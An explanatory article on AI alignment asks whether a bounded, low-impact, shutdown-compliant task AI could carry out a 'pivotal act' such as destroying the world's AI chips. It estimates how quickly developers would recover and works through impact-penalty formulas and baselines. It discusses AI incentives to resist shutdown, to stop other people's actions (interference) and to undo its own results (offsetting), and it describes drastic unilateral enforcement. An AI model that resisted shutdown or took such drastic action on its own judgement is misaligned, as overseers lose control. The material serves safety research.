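# Can a safely limited AI carry out a pivotal act? Lasting effects, low impact and shutdown

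## Pivotal acts, limited tasks and three safety requirements

A pivotal act is an action, usually carried out with advanced AI, that greatly and lastingly raises the chance that humanity survives the arrival of AI. The term is used in AI alignment, the study of how to make capable AI systems do what their makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, described it in 2015 on Arbital, a website of encyclopedia-style articles. If one group builds a very capable AI and makes it safe, other groups may be close behind. If one of them builds an unsafe AI a few months later, the first group's care will have achieved very little. The first group could use its AI to carry out a pivotal act that changes this situation.

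Yudkowsky and others who proposed this use of AI also wanted the AI to be limited. It should do a bounded task, affect little else and stop when its operators tell it to. These limits seem to conflict with the aim of changing the world's future. How much they conflict depends on what a pivotal act has to achieve and what each limit forbids.

### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's definition, in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The term originally also covered disasters, such as an AI wiping out humanity, so researchers had no precise word for actions that ensure a good outcome. Since late 2021, they have reserved "pivotal act" for events that ensure a good outcome or make one drastically more likely, while the bad counterpart is an existential catastrophe.

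Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded", meaning that he asks people not to stretch it. He expects that when a project is shown to matter less than its backers hoped, they will be tempted to look for a roundabout way in which it is still relevant. One of his examples is an AI so tightly confined that it can only output machine-checkable proofs of theorems its operators chose in advance. It would advance mathematics, which is useful to alignment research, but many other things also contribute to mathematics, and the next group's AI would be as dangerous as before. He contrasts this with an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs them as simulations at ten thousand times normal speed. The simulated researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be the only ones of their kind, with decades or centuries to work without the rush everyone else faces.

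He also compares the situation to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, with red ones good and black ones fatal. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises it from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, don't qualify either.

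People most often stretch the term "pivotal act" when they apply it to delaying AI. The writer Raemon complains in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that people use it for anything that would hold AI back for a few years or decades. A reply to Raemon sensibly adds that six years of delay would be enough if someone also had a plan that needed only six years to work. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until the problem is solved.

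The acts on Yudkowsky's list are all speculative. They include raising human intelligence far above current levels, running human minds on computers at high speed, and preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. He considers a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies a borderline case.

### Why the proposals use a limited AI

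Most of these acts look easier with a very capable AI than without one. Such an AI could be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement, or a "genie", which carries out orders. A task AI is a genie that can finish each order with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons to expect that a task AI would be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during the work, and it needs only as much power as the job requires. Most important, its makers have less to specify. Telling an AI what it means to cure cancer without killing patients is hard, but probably less hard than giving it a complete account of everything that people value. The page describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A task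 AI also creates a moral hazard, because the people who hold it go on choosing what to do with it for as long as they have it.

MIRI (2017) built a strategy on this idea by reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. It argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to think about its long-term future, and that somebody must first end the "acute risk period", the years in which AI might cause a catastrophe at any time. That requires technology that does not yet exist. MIRI thought the most likely way to get it soon enough was a task AI that automates a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs. The AI should have only the capabilities it needs, since MIRI expected every further capability to make alignment harder.

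The proposal therefore depends on finding a pivotal act that would make an AI much safer to build if it did only that act. Yudkowsky treats the question of which act that is as the central one about limited AI. Google Maps is safe, and so is a rock with a sum painted on it, but neither can carry out a pivotal act. Most acts that would be large enough seem to need general intelligence, which does not divide neatly into permitted and forbidden parts. As Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out, a generally intelligent AI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its builders cannot make one strong and keep the other weak.

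In the comments on the task AI page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that building a task AI instead of a sovereign helps much. He argued that an AI that can follow an order such as "do no harm" must already predict well what its users would regard as harm, and so hardly needs their constant instructions. An AI that does wait for instructions, he added, will be slow, because people have to take part in every longer-term decision. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could make a burrito cautiously without any idea of what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. He put the probability that a sovereign is a lot harder to build at more than half.

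Nobody has carried out a pivotal act, and many researchers reject the strategy. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argues that an AI company does harm even by intending to carry one out, and in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he argues for many smaller steps by many institutions. A critic who replied to Raemon objected more generally that complex systems such as nuclear power plants become safe through layers of ordinary precautions, and that heroic interventions contribute little. The other side answered that we can't use a rule of thumb about complex systems to determine whether AI is an exception to it. That is fair, but it is no evidence that AI is an exception. MIRI changed course in 2023 and now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its president, Nate Soares, argued for a ban on research towards superintelligence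 in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

### The broom and the cauldron

The strict definition of a task is less obvious than it looks. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* works through the standard example, from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it keeps pouring until it has flooded the workshop.

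Suppose that the broom is a machine that scores an outcome 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock, and 0 if it is not. This goal seems modest, since it concerns one cauldron, has a deadline and caps the score at 1, but it never gives the broom a reason to stop. The broom does not know for certain which outcome it will get, so it chooses the action with the highest expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron will be full enough in time. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, supposes that the broom puts this probability at 99.9 percent, because the cauldron might have a leak or the broom's camera might be faulty. One more bucket raises the probability very slightly, and nothing in the score counts against effort, so the broom fetches the bucket. A reasoner of this kind never becomes completely certain,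 so some further effort always improves the expected score.

A different decision rule removes the problem: the broom accepts any plan that makes the cauldron at least 95 percent likely to be full. It finds such a plan, carries it out and stops. Another bucket would still raise the probability, but a plan gets no extra credit for exceeding the threshold. The goal is the same as before, but the broom no longer looks for the best way to reach it.

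Yudkowsky regards the second rule as a task "so far as we know", but he notes that it guarantees little. A plan that floods the whole workshop also makes the cauldron at least 95 percent likely to be full, so the rule permits it. The rule also doesn't restrict anything that happens after one o'clock, even the destruction of the world. And some process inside the machine, such as one that manages its memory, might be an open-ended maximiser even if the top-level goal is not open-ended.

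### Three requirements

These gaps explain why the safety proposals require several properties at once. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, illustrates the gaps with a deliberately silly order to paint all cars pink.

To finish within bounds, the AI has to treat the order as something it can complete. It paints the cars on Earth pink, becomes reasonably confident that it has painted them all, and stops. It does not go on to fill the galaxy with small pink cars, or paint every object that has a tiny chance of being a car. The job may still be enormous, because Earth has a great many cars. The requirement only rules out goals that the AI could always advance further with more effort.

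An AI could finish painting the cars promptly and still do great damage, for instance by using poisonous paint or paint made of microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done. It must therefore also change little else, a requirement researchers call low impact. Arbital's *Low impact* says that any list of harms to avoid would have omissions that matter once the AI gains abilities its makers did not foresee, because "harm" depends on a complicated set of human values. "Large change" may be a simpler idea than "bad change", and an AI that avoids all large side effects would avoid the disastrous ones. The requirement must still allow some consequences, such as the owners noticing that their cars are pink.

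Operators need to be able to stop the AI if they discover halfway through that their order was a mistake. In *Shutdown problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks for an AI that suspends itself safely when a button is pressed and tries neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. This is difficult because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch the coffee, or paint the cars, if it is off. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) observes that if the AI has already released painting machines, they may carry on after it stops. He therefore wants an abort command that reaches the machines too.

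An AI can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. The broom with the 95 percent rule may flood the workshop while finishing its work. An AI with a perfect stop button may still have a goal that never ends. An AI that aims for low impact may work endlessly to make its impact a little smaller.

### The apparent conflict

Put the two sets of demands together and an argument suggests itself:

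1. A pivotal act must leave the world very different, for a long time, from how it would otherwise have been.
2. Some pivotal acts keep that difference in place with machines that go on working unattended.
3. The first very capable AI is safe to use only if it finishes within bounds, changes little else and stops on command.
4. An AI that meets these requirements leaves behind neither a large lasting difference nor any working machines.
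5. Therefore no AI that is safe to use can carry out a pivotal act.

Premise 1 follows from the definition, and premise 3 states what the proposals require. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which combines two claims. The first is about lasting effects, which are differences in the world that remain after the AI has stopped, whether or not anything is still running. An example is a pink car that stays pink for ten years. The second is about continuing operation, which is the activity of machines or programs after the AI has finished or its operators have switched it off. An example is a swarm of robots that patrols the roads for ten years and repaints any car whose owner has changed the colour.

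The full conclusion depends on the claim about lasting effects, which looks false if its words are read in their ordinary sense. Limiting the AI's effort does not limit how long the result lasts. An AI that changes little else may still change what its users asked it to change. Pressing the stop button does not return the cars to their old colours. The claim may still hold for particular designs, because a formula that penalises change does not automatically distinguish the changes users wanted from the rest. *Low impact* describes the pivotal act as a hard case for this reason, since a successful act would alter the fate of many galaxies.

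If only the claim about continuing operation is true, premise 2 matters, and the conclusion covers only acts that depend on unattended machines. The requirements do seem to conflict with those acts. If robots patrol for decades, it is doubtful that the job has ended, and an abort command that stopped them would also end the protection they provide. Not every candidate act has this problem. People with greatly enhanced intelligence would keep it after the AI was gone, whereas microscopic machines that destroyed advanced computer chips and blocked their replacement would have to keep working. The fifty simulated researchers are an intermediate case, because their computers must keep running but human operators could run them.

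## Why the effect must last and what keeps it going

The standard example of a pivotal act is destroying the world's AI chips. Developers train large AI models mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do very many calculations at once, linking thousands of them in data centres. In Yudkowsky's version, an aligned AI designs microscopic machines that spread through the open air, find these data centres and melt the GPUs. He wrote in an online forum that the act counts as pivotal if the machines also stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, because that suspends AI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", but not if they cause only a short and costly interruption.

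Yudkowsky does not want anyone to do this. He calls the example unrealistic and says it is far from the easiest act to align. The machines would have to cross the whole surface of the Earth without harming people or vital infrastructure, and the AI's makers would have to get a great many details right. He has an easier act in mind but does not name it, and he admits that it is also far outside ordinary politics. He keeps using the GPU example because it shows how powerful an act would have to be, and because vaguer proposals sound less frightening than they are. One forum participant questioned whether hearing that the real plan is something equally extreme reassures anyone who is worried.

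The example involves melting the chips once and then stopping people from making more for as long as anyone wants to. Another participant said that melting the GPUs without preventing new production would not be a pivotal act. An estimate of how quickly AI developers could recover suggests that this is right.

### How long destruction alone would last

Suppose the act destroys 99.9 percent of the world's AI computing power, nobody ever rebuilds any of it, and nothing else holds AI developers back. They would still find better algorithms, so training a model of a given ability would take less and less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the amount falls about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, measured how much capability rises with extra computing within three generations of Meta's Llama models,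 and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms.

The recovery time that follows from this rate is an original estimate, which Ho and colleagues do not make. After *t* years of sixfold gains, a given amount of computing does the work of 6^*t* times as much today. Developers have made up a thousandfold loss when 6^*t* = 1000, which gives

*t* = ln(1000) / ln(6) ≈ 3.9 years.

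At that point they can train anything that the full stock of chips could have trained the day before the act. Destroying more chips helps little, because each further tenfold reduction in computing power adds only ln(10)/ln(6), or about 1.3, years of delay. An act that destroyed 99 percent of the computing power would delay them by 2.6 years, and one that destroyed 99.9999 percent would delay them by 7.7.

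The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50, mainly because estimates of how much extra computing helps differ across the three Llama generations. At 1, algorithms do not improve and the loss is permanent. An earlier paper by Ho and others estimated that the computing needed falls about threefold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, can account for gains of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds much larger gains, of 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the model that needs the least computing to reach a level of ability another model has already reached. Developers after the act would be in a similar position, because they would also be catching up with a known level.

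| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Basis | Years to make up a 99.9% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 9.3 |
| 3-fold | the earlier paper by Ho and others | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high | 1.7 |

Progress in 2026 makes the slow rows seem less likely to describe normal conditions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More computing and better data also reduce this error, so the acceleration does not directly give a new yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

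The calculation also assumes that the largest training runs use the whole stock of chips, so that a thousandfold loss makes them a thousand times smaller. This assumption makes the act look more effective than it may be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. A thousandth of that is about 15,000 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. A developer who gathered all of them and ran them at a third of their top speed would perform 10^26 operations in less than eight months. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that training the leading models of 2025 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 operations. So a determined developer might repeat many of that year's training runs without better algorithms. Gathering the chips would be hard,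 though, and the many experiments that precede a final training run need computing power too.

### What scarcity would do to research

Those experiments are the most obvious reason to expect slower gains after the loss. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in computing contributes to algorithmic progress, so in its model a slowdown in computing slows AI progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. Where AI systems do part of the research, losing the chips would also remove most of the researchers.

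A further reason, found by Gundlach and colleagues, is that the most valuable algorithms help more at larger scales. They measure an improvement by a function *f*, where the new algorithm performs as well with computing *C*/*f*(*C*) as the old one does with *C*. The largest advance in the period was the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. For that advance *f* grows with *C*, so developers who lost their chips would also lose some of the algorithm's benefit, which they would keep in full if *f* were constant. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, an early Transformer would need 352 times less.

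At the smallest scales, all the algorithms of 2012 to 2023 together gave a gain of less than 100-fold. That is at most about 1.5-fold a year over eleven years, and at that rate a thousandfold loss would take more than sixteen years to make up. This is an extreme case, because the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that are set in training), and a developer with even a few hundred H100s could work at far greater scales.

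Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that scale has a small effect on measured progress. In his invented example, a company's largest training run grows from 10^25 operations to 3 × 10^25 in a year. The company's usual method of comparison shows that its algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient, but testing the new algorithms at the old scale would show a gain of 2.5 times. The difference is modest because AI companies probably compare models only months apart, which leaves little time for extra computing to inflate the figure. However, Davidson's argument applies where computing stays constant. A thousandfold cut in computing would take developers back to a scale at which some algorithms they already use work less well, so they could lose some of their past gains as well as some of their future ones.

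There is better evidence that research could continue. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models and estimated how much computing the original experiments took. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations. The Transformer came from experiments on a single machine with eight older GPUs, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with most of the progress they could measure, yet it took little computing to discover, although its benefits required large training runs.

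Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and many later tests at larger scales, and the computing power required was more than doubling each year. He projects that the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, still a small part of the 15,000 that would remain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long shortage researchers might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some advances work with little computing power, and concludes that hardware controls alone cannot stop progress. The shortage would probably lengthen the 3.9 years, but nobody can say by how much.

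Rebuilding would shorten them again. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was less than a year old. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the factories survived and kept up that growth, they would replace the whole stock within eight or nine months.

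An act that destroyed the factories too would delay AI for longer. One forum participant still refused to call it pivotal, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would have made the old chips sufficient. The participant added that a ten-year delay would be worth a great deal to someone who expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, because it would multiply the time for solving alignment by 5 to 20. That is a good argument for valuing the delay, but the world would be safe afterwards only if someone had solved alignment in that time.

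### Changes that need no upkeep

If the delay has to last longer than recovery would take, something must prevent the recovery. The simplest candidate is an inert change, such as melting chips, which lasts without anything running to maintain it. The AI and its operators need judgement only beforehand, when they decide what to destroy.

People can get round an inert change to hardware by carrying on as before. They may not even have to replace the GPUs, because, as a forum participant pointed out, ordinary processors, the general-purpose chips in every computer, can do much of the same work. The participant recalled research from about five years earlier in which a large group of ordinary processors matched the GPUs of the time, though the researchers worked for Intel, which sells ordinary processors. An act could destroy those processors as well, but they also run supply chains, offices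 and most of the rest of the economy. The participant described a trade-off in which each extra computer destroyed slows AI a little more and does a little more economic damage. At the extreme, nobody has any computers and AI development stops indefinitely.

Some inert changes would hold up much better because few people would want to undo them. Another forum participant asked whether anything other than a solution to the alignment problem could count as pivotal. A published solution would stay known without a machine to maintain it. Developers could still ignore it, especially if it made their systems slower or more expensive, so publishing it would not by itself protect anyone. But they could not undo it the way a chip manufacturer can replace lost chips.

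### Devices that follow a fixed rule

A second way to make the destruction last is to leave behind devices that repeat it. Purely as an illustration, someone in the forum imagined microscopic machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and otherwise do almost nothing. The idea is attractive because such a machine doesn't plan or learn, but only applies one test to each object it encounters.

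The machines would have to keep running, and replace any that broke, for as long as the prevention was supposed to last. They would need little judgement, because their designer would have to build it all into a test that still gave the right answer decades later. A critic in the forum asked how the machines would identify a computer. Another predicted that people would evade the machines' definition of a GPU. Chip designers could work out which features the machines checked for and produce an AI chip that passed as a permitted processor. Developers could also divide the work among many small computers that the rule allowed. The critic's example was SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life.

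A fixed rule also weakens over time, even if everyone obeys it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), treaties have this problem because, as chips and algorithms improve, inspectors have to monitor more and more hardware to catch a model of the same ability. The recovery calculation applies here too, since a permanent cap at a thousandth of the dangerous amount of computing limits a developer as much as losing 99.9 percent of the chips and never rebuilding them. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the cap stops working after 3.9 years.

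Yudkowsky's limit of one networked GPU is far stricter. At the same rate, developers would need about nine years to make up the difference between 15 million H100s and one. Algorithms may never improve that much, since a program presumably needs some minimum amount of computing to be dangerous, but nobody knows what that minimum is. The critic who asked about the definition of a computer imagined a rule against anything that performs more than 10^15 operations a second, "except humans, of course". If a human brain works at about that speed, which is a very rough guess, a single H100 already matches it. The limit would then suspend development indefinitely only if someone lowered it as algorithms improved.

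### Enforcers that adapt

An enforcer that adapts can lower the limit, and it can rewrite its test when people find a way past it. In response to the points about ordinary processors and disguised chips, a defender of the GPU example agreed that further moves of this kind might be needed to keep the situation changed, but said that whoever could carry out the first act could also make those moves.

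That is plausible as a claim about ability. Yudkowsky similarly says that machines able to find and melt GPUs all over Earth could probably melt other things with little extra trouble. But the concession turns a single act into an ongoing task. The group can never be sure that it has made its last move, because somebody may always attempt another evasion. The AI therefore has to stay in service, leave behind a capable enough replacement, or hand the work over to people.

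The work also takes much judgement. The enforcer must distinguish dangerous AI projects from harmless computing such as weather forecasting, recognise designs that did not exist when it was built, and decide how much harm it may do to stop a dangerous project. The same critic asked why anyone expected even the simple rule about operations per second to be dramatically easier to build safely than a solution to alignment. That question is harder to answer for a machine that writes its own rules. Its makers would also need a way to verify it before leaving it to run for decades.

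Hiding a project from such an enforcer might be difficult, but opponents could also target the people behind it. One participant expected the nearest government to arrest the team and confiscate its AI as soon as the act took place. Yudkowsky agreed that he could not see how the team would get into a position to act in anything like the present world, though he found it easier to picture an emergency pact with a small state such as Singapore. His critic answered that larger governments would be tempted to seize the AI from a small state. A third participant suggested that Singapore would be much less attractive to threaten if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. This deterrent also depends on continued operation, because it fails once the ally can no longer carry out the threat. Yudkowsky counts keeping the situation stable afterwards as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act.

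### Temporary prevention

Enforcement doesn't have to last forever. Yudkowsky's phrase "pending an unlock" implies that somebody can end the suspension, and Arbital's list of pivotal acts includes a preference for preventing hostile superintelligences "only temporarily". The definition requires a large positive difference in the very distant future but doesn't specify how long any particular barrier must stand. A thirty-year halt could make that difference if people used it to learn how to build safe AI.

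An end date makes the enforcer's task easier. The enforcer has to last until a solution is found, which may take decades, but not for as long as civilisation does. The operators must also decide when to lift the suspension and what to build next, and they may have to do so quickly. They would not face that decision if the chips had been melted.

*Shutting down all competing AI projects*, a forum post first titled "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time", makes this argument in detail. It assumes almost everything that supporters of pivotal acts could want. In its scenario, a group of people has raised its own intelligence over several generations of improvement. The group's limited AI runs the members' minds on computers, permanently removes the threat from every competing project, and keeps everyone calm and sane. A majority of the group can vote at any time to launch a sovereign,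 an AI that acts on its own judgement, or to take away a member's vote.

The newest and most capable generation then discovers that the latest improvement has changed its values. The others may notice at any time and exclude it. Its best chance of influencing the sovereign is to persuade the others, and it is likely to be very persuasive, to launch one quickly using a popular design that nobody has studied properly. The post calls this "internal time pressure". The design may have a flaw that longer study would have found. As evidence that such flaws escape notice, the post cites a prominent proposal for combining the wishes of all humanity. For many years nobody noticed that the proposal would have given extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake.

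The post's second scenario involves only ordinary people, who together control the limited AI and can launch a sovereign by a two-thirds vote. One side has the votes today, but its majority shrinks every year, so it acts while it still can.

A reader objected that an act which fails to gain ample time is not pivotal. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky counts the creation of fifty simulated researchers as pivotal, even though they might fail to solve alignment. The reply is correct about the definition. The post's author changed the title anyway, because the limited AI in the story might do more harm than good. It prevents a rival's AI from killing everyone, but it also makes it more likely that somebody will build an AI with a terrible goal.

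The scenarios are invented, and the post acknowledges that every added detail makes a story less probable. But they show that a permanent barrier against outsiders does not guarantee its owners time to think. A compulsory waiting period before any launch would relieve some of the pressure, but something would also have to keep operating, perhaps for decades, to enforce it against the people in charge.

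### Which acts need continuing operation

A change needs upkeep mainly if someone will try to reverse it. Chips and the AI built with them are valuable, so an act that takes chips away needs ongoing enforcement if the delay has to last more than a few years. A lasting cap on computing and a world government that monitors dangerous technology need it too. In all these cases, the enforcers could be people instead of machines.

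A short delay might not need an enforcer. If the group that built the first aligned AI already had a plan that needed only two years, the loss of the chips and factories might delay other developers for long enough. This would be a considerable risk, since at the fastest rate in the table the delay ends after 1.7 years, and a developer who gathered enough of the surviving chips might not have to wait for better algorithms.

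Acts that give people something they want to keep need a lasting effect, but they don't need a machine working unattended to maintain it. A solution to alignment stays known, and people with greatly enhanced intelligence would have little reason to give it up. The operators of the fifty simulated researchers would want to keep the computers on, and at ten thousand times normal speed the researchers would each do more than eight hundred years of work in a month. The claim that pivotal acts require machines working unattended is therefore true only of acts that hold other people back for a long time and that people cannot or will not enforce themselves.

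## How impact penalties score a lasting change

A limited AI can carry out a pivotal act only if its designers can specify "change little else" in a way that still permits the act. The most detailed attempts come from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose the actions that bring it the most numerical reward. The designers subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent changes the world. The penalty for a lasting change can be very large, quite small or zero, depending on design choices that look purely technical.

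### Reward minus weighted change

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the basic idea as *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures impact and the number *μ* sets how much impact matters. They capped *u* and left *R* uncapped, so that no degree of success could pay for an unlimited impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply the idea at every step of the agent's activity. On each step the agent receives

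*r* − *λ* · *d*(*s*; *s′*).

Here *r* is the reward for the task on that step, *s* is the current state of the world, and *s′* is the baseline state the designers compare it with. The deviation measure *d* gives the distance between the two states, and the weight *λ* converts that distance into lost reward. If an agent can save a few seconds by walking into a vase, a moderate penalty for breaking the vase makes the agent walk around it. The same penalty does not stop the agent from breaking eggs for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is much larger. Similarly, an agent could carry out a pivotal act if the reward for the act exceeds the penalty.

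As their deviation measure, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(reach(*s′*; *x*) − reach(*s*; *x*), 0).

The sum runs over every state *x* in *S*, the set of all possible states, and |*S*| is its size. Reach(*s*; *x*) is the expected value of *δ*^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *s* to *x* by the best route, and *δ* is a discount for distance, at most 1. With *δ* = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With *δ* = 1, only the chance of ever arriving matters. *d* is the average loss of reachability, and the "max" means that gains do not count. If *δ* = 1 and an action puts a quarter of all states permanently out of reach, *d* is 0.25.

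Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Under their method, attainable utility preservation, an agent that takes action *a* in state *s* receives

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward. Both sums run over a set of auxiliary goals, which the designers supply and which need not relate to the task. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The division makes the penalty independent of the units in which the designers score the goals. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could collect 5 on each after doing nothing. An action that changes these amounts to 3 and 6 has an impact of (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3, because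 gains count as well as losses.

Both measures depend on what the agent could do afterwards, which leads to odd scores for pivotal acts. If an AI melts the world's AI chips and could rebuild them, relative reachability with *δ* = 1 gives it almost no penalty for the lost chips, because the AI can still reach a world with working chips, even though nobody else can. If the AI publishes a solution to the alignment problem, it can no longer reach any state in which nobody knows the solution, unless it could make everyone forget. The measure can therefore give the gentler act a larger penalty.

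### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the designers switched the agent on. Another is inaction throughout, the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The third, stepwise inaction, is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing on the latest step.

To see what each does to a lasting effect, suppose that an action produces a change which *d*, multiplied by the weight, values at *p* for as long as the change exists. The agent discounts the future at 0.99 per step, so a charge *k* steps ahead counts for 0.99^*k* of its size. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, the agent pays *p* on every step. If the change is permanent, the total is

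*p* + 0.99*p* + 0.99²*p* + … = *p* / (1 − 0.99) = 100*p*.

If the change lasts ten steps, the total penalty is 100*p* · (1 − 0.99^10), or about 9.6*p*, so the penalty for a permanent change is only about ten times as large. A change that lasts 69 steps gets half the permanent penalty, and all the steps after the 500th together add less than *p*. The penalty for a thirty-year halt to AI development depends on the length of a step. It is practically the same as for a permanent halt if a step is a day, but 26*p* instead of 100*p* if a step is a year. The penalty for permanence grows as the AI gives more weight to the distant future. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 raises the permanent penalty to 1,000*p* and leaves the ten-step penalty near 10*p*.

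The stepwise baseline penalizes a change only when the agent takes the action, because by the next step the change is part of the baseline. Comparing only the present states would miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore have the agent predict two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, assuming it does nothing further in either. They weight a difference *k* steps ahead by (1 − *γ*)*γ*^*k*, where *γ* is the discount factor, and these weights add up to 1. If a change makes a difference of *p* at every step it lasts, a permanent change receives a single penalty of *p*, and a ten-step change receives about 0.096*p* when *γ* = 0.99.

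| Baseline | Permanent effect | Ten-step effect | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100*p* | 9.6*p* | The agent stops changes that other people make |
| Inaction throughout | 100*p* | 9.6*p* | The agent undoes its own result |
| Stepwise inaction | *p* | 0.096*p* | The agent has no reason to limit harm it has already paid for |

The stepwise figures are exactly a hundredth of the others, so a designer could cancel the difference by making the weight a hundred times larger. The more important difference is whether the agent has a reason to reverse what it has achieved. With inaction as the baseline, the agent keeps incurring penalties after the act and can reduce them by reversing the result, which researchers call offsetting, whereas with the stepwise baseline it has already incurred the whole penalty and gains nothing by doing so.

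Under a stepwise penalty, the agent also gains nothing by cleaning up. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast assumes that it will do nothing afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, and closing the door does not remove the earlier penalty. A measure that counts gains as well as losses would even penalise the agent for saving the vase. Similarly, an AI that released machines to melt chips would be penalised for the forecast damage on release, and would then have no reason to call the machines back when they started to do harm.

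An effect that the AI must keep up by its own activity receives the same total penalty under the stepwise baseline, but spread over many steps. Suppose that the effect lapses as soon as the AI stops. Each further step of upkeep then adds one step's worth of difference, with a penalty of 0.01*p*, and over an unlimited future the discounted penalties again add up to *p*. This calculation assumes that stopping does no harm beyond the lapse. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing can be disastrous in tasks that need continuous control, such as driving on a motorway, so inaction is a poor standard of safety.

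### Stopping other people and freezing the world

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to walk to a particular square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it takes the world further from its starting state, and an agent penalized for this distance takes the sushi off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

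Their 2020 paper defines this precisely. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the impact term left, some behaviour scores better than the default behaviour. The paper's own method rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Without a baseline, this method creates an incentive to interfere even in a world with just two states. By default the world moves from the old state to the new one and can never return, but the agent can hold it in the old state. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gains by holding it there unless future tasks that need the new state are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need the old one.

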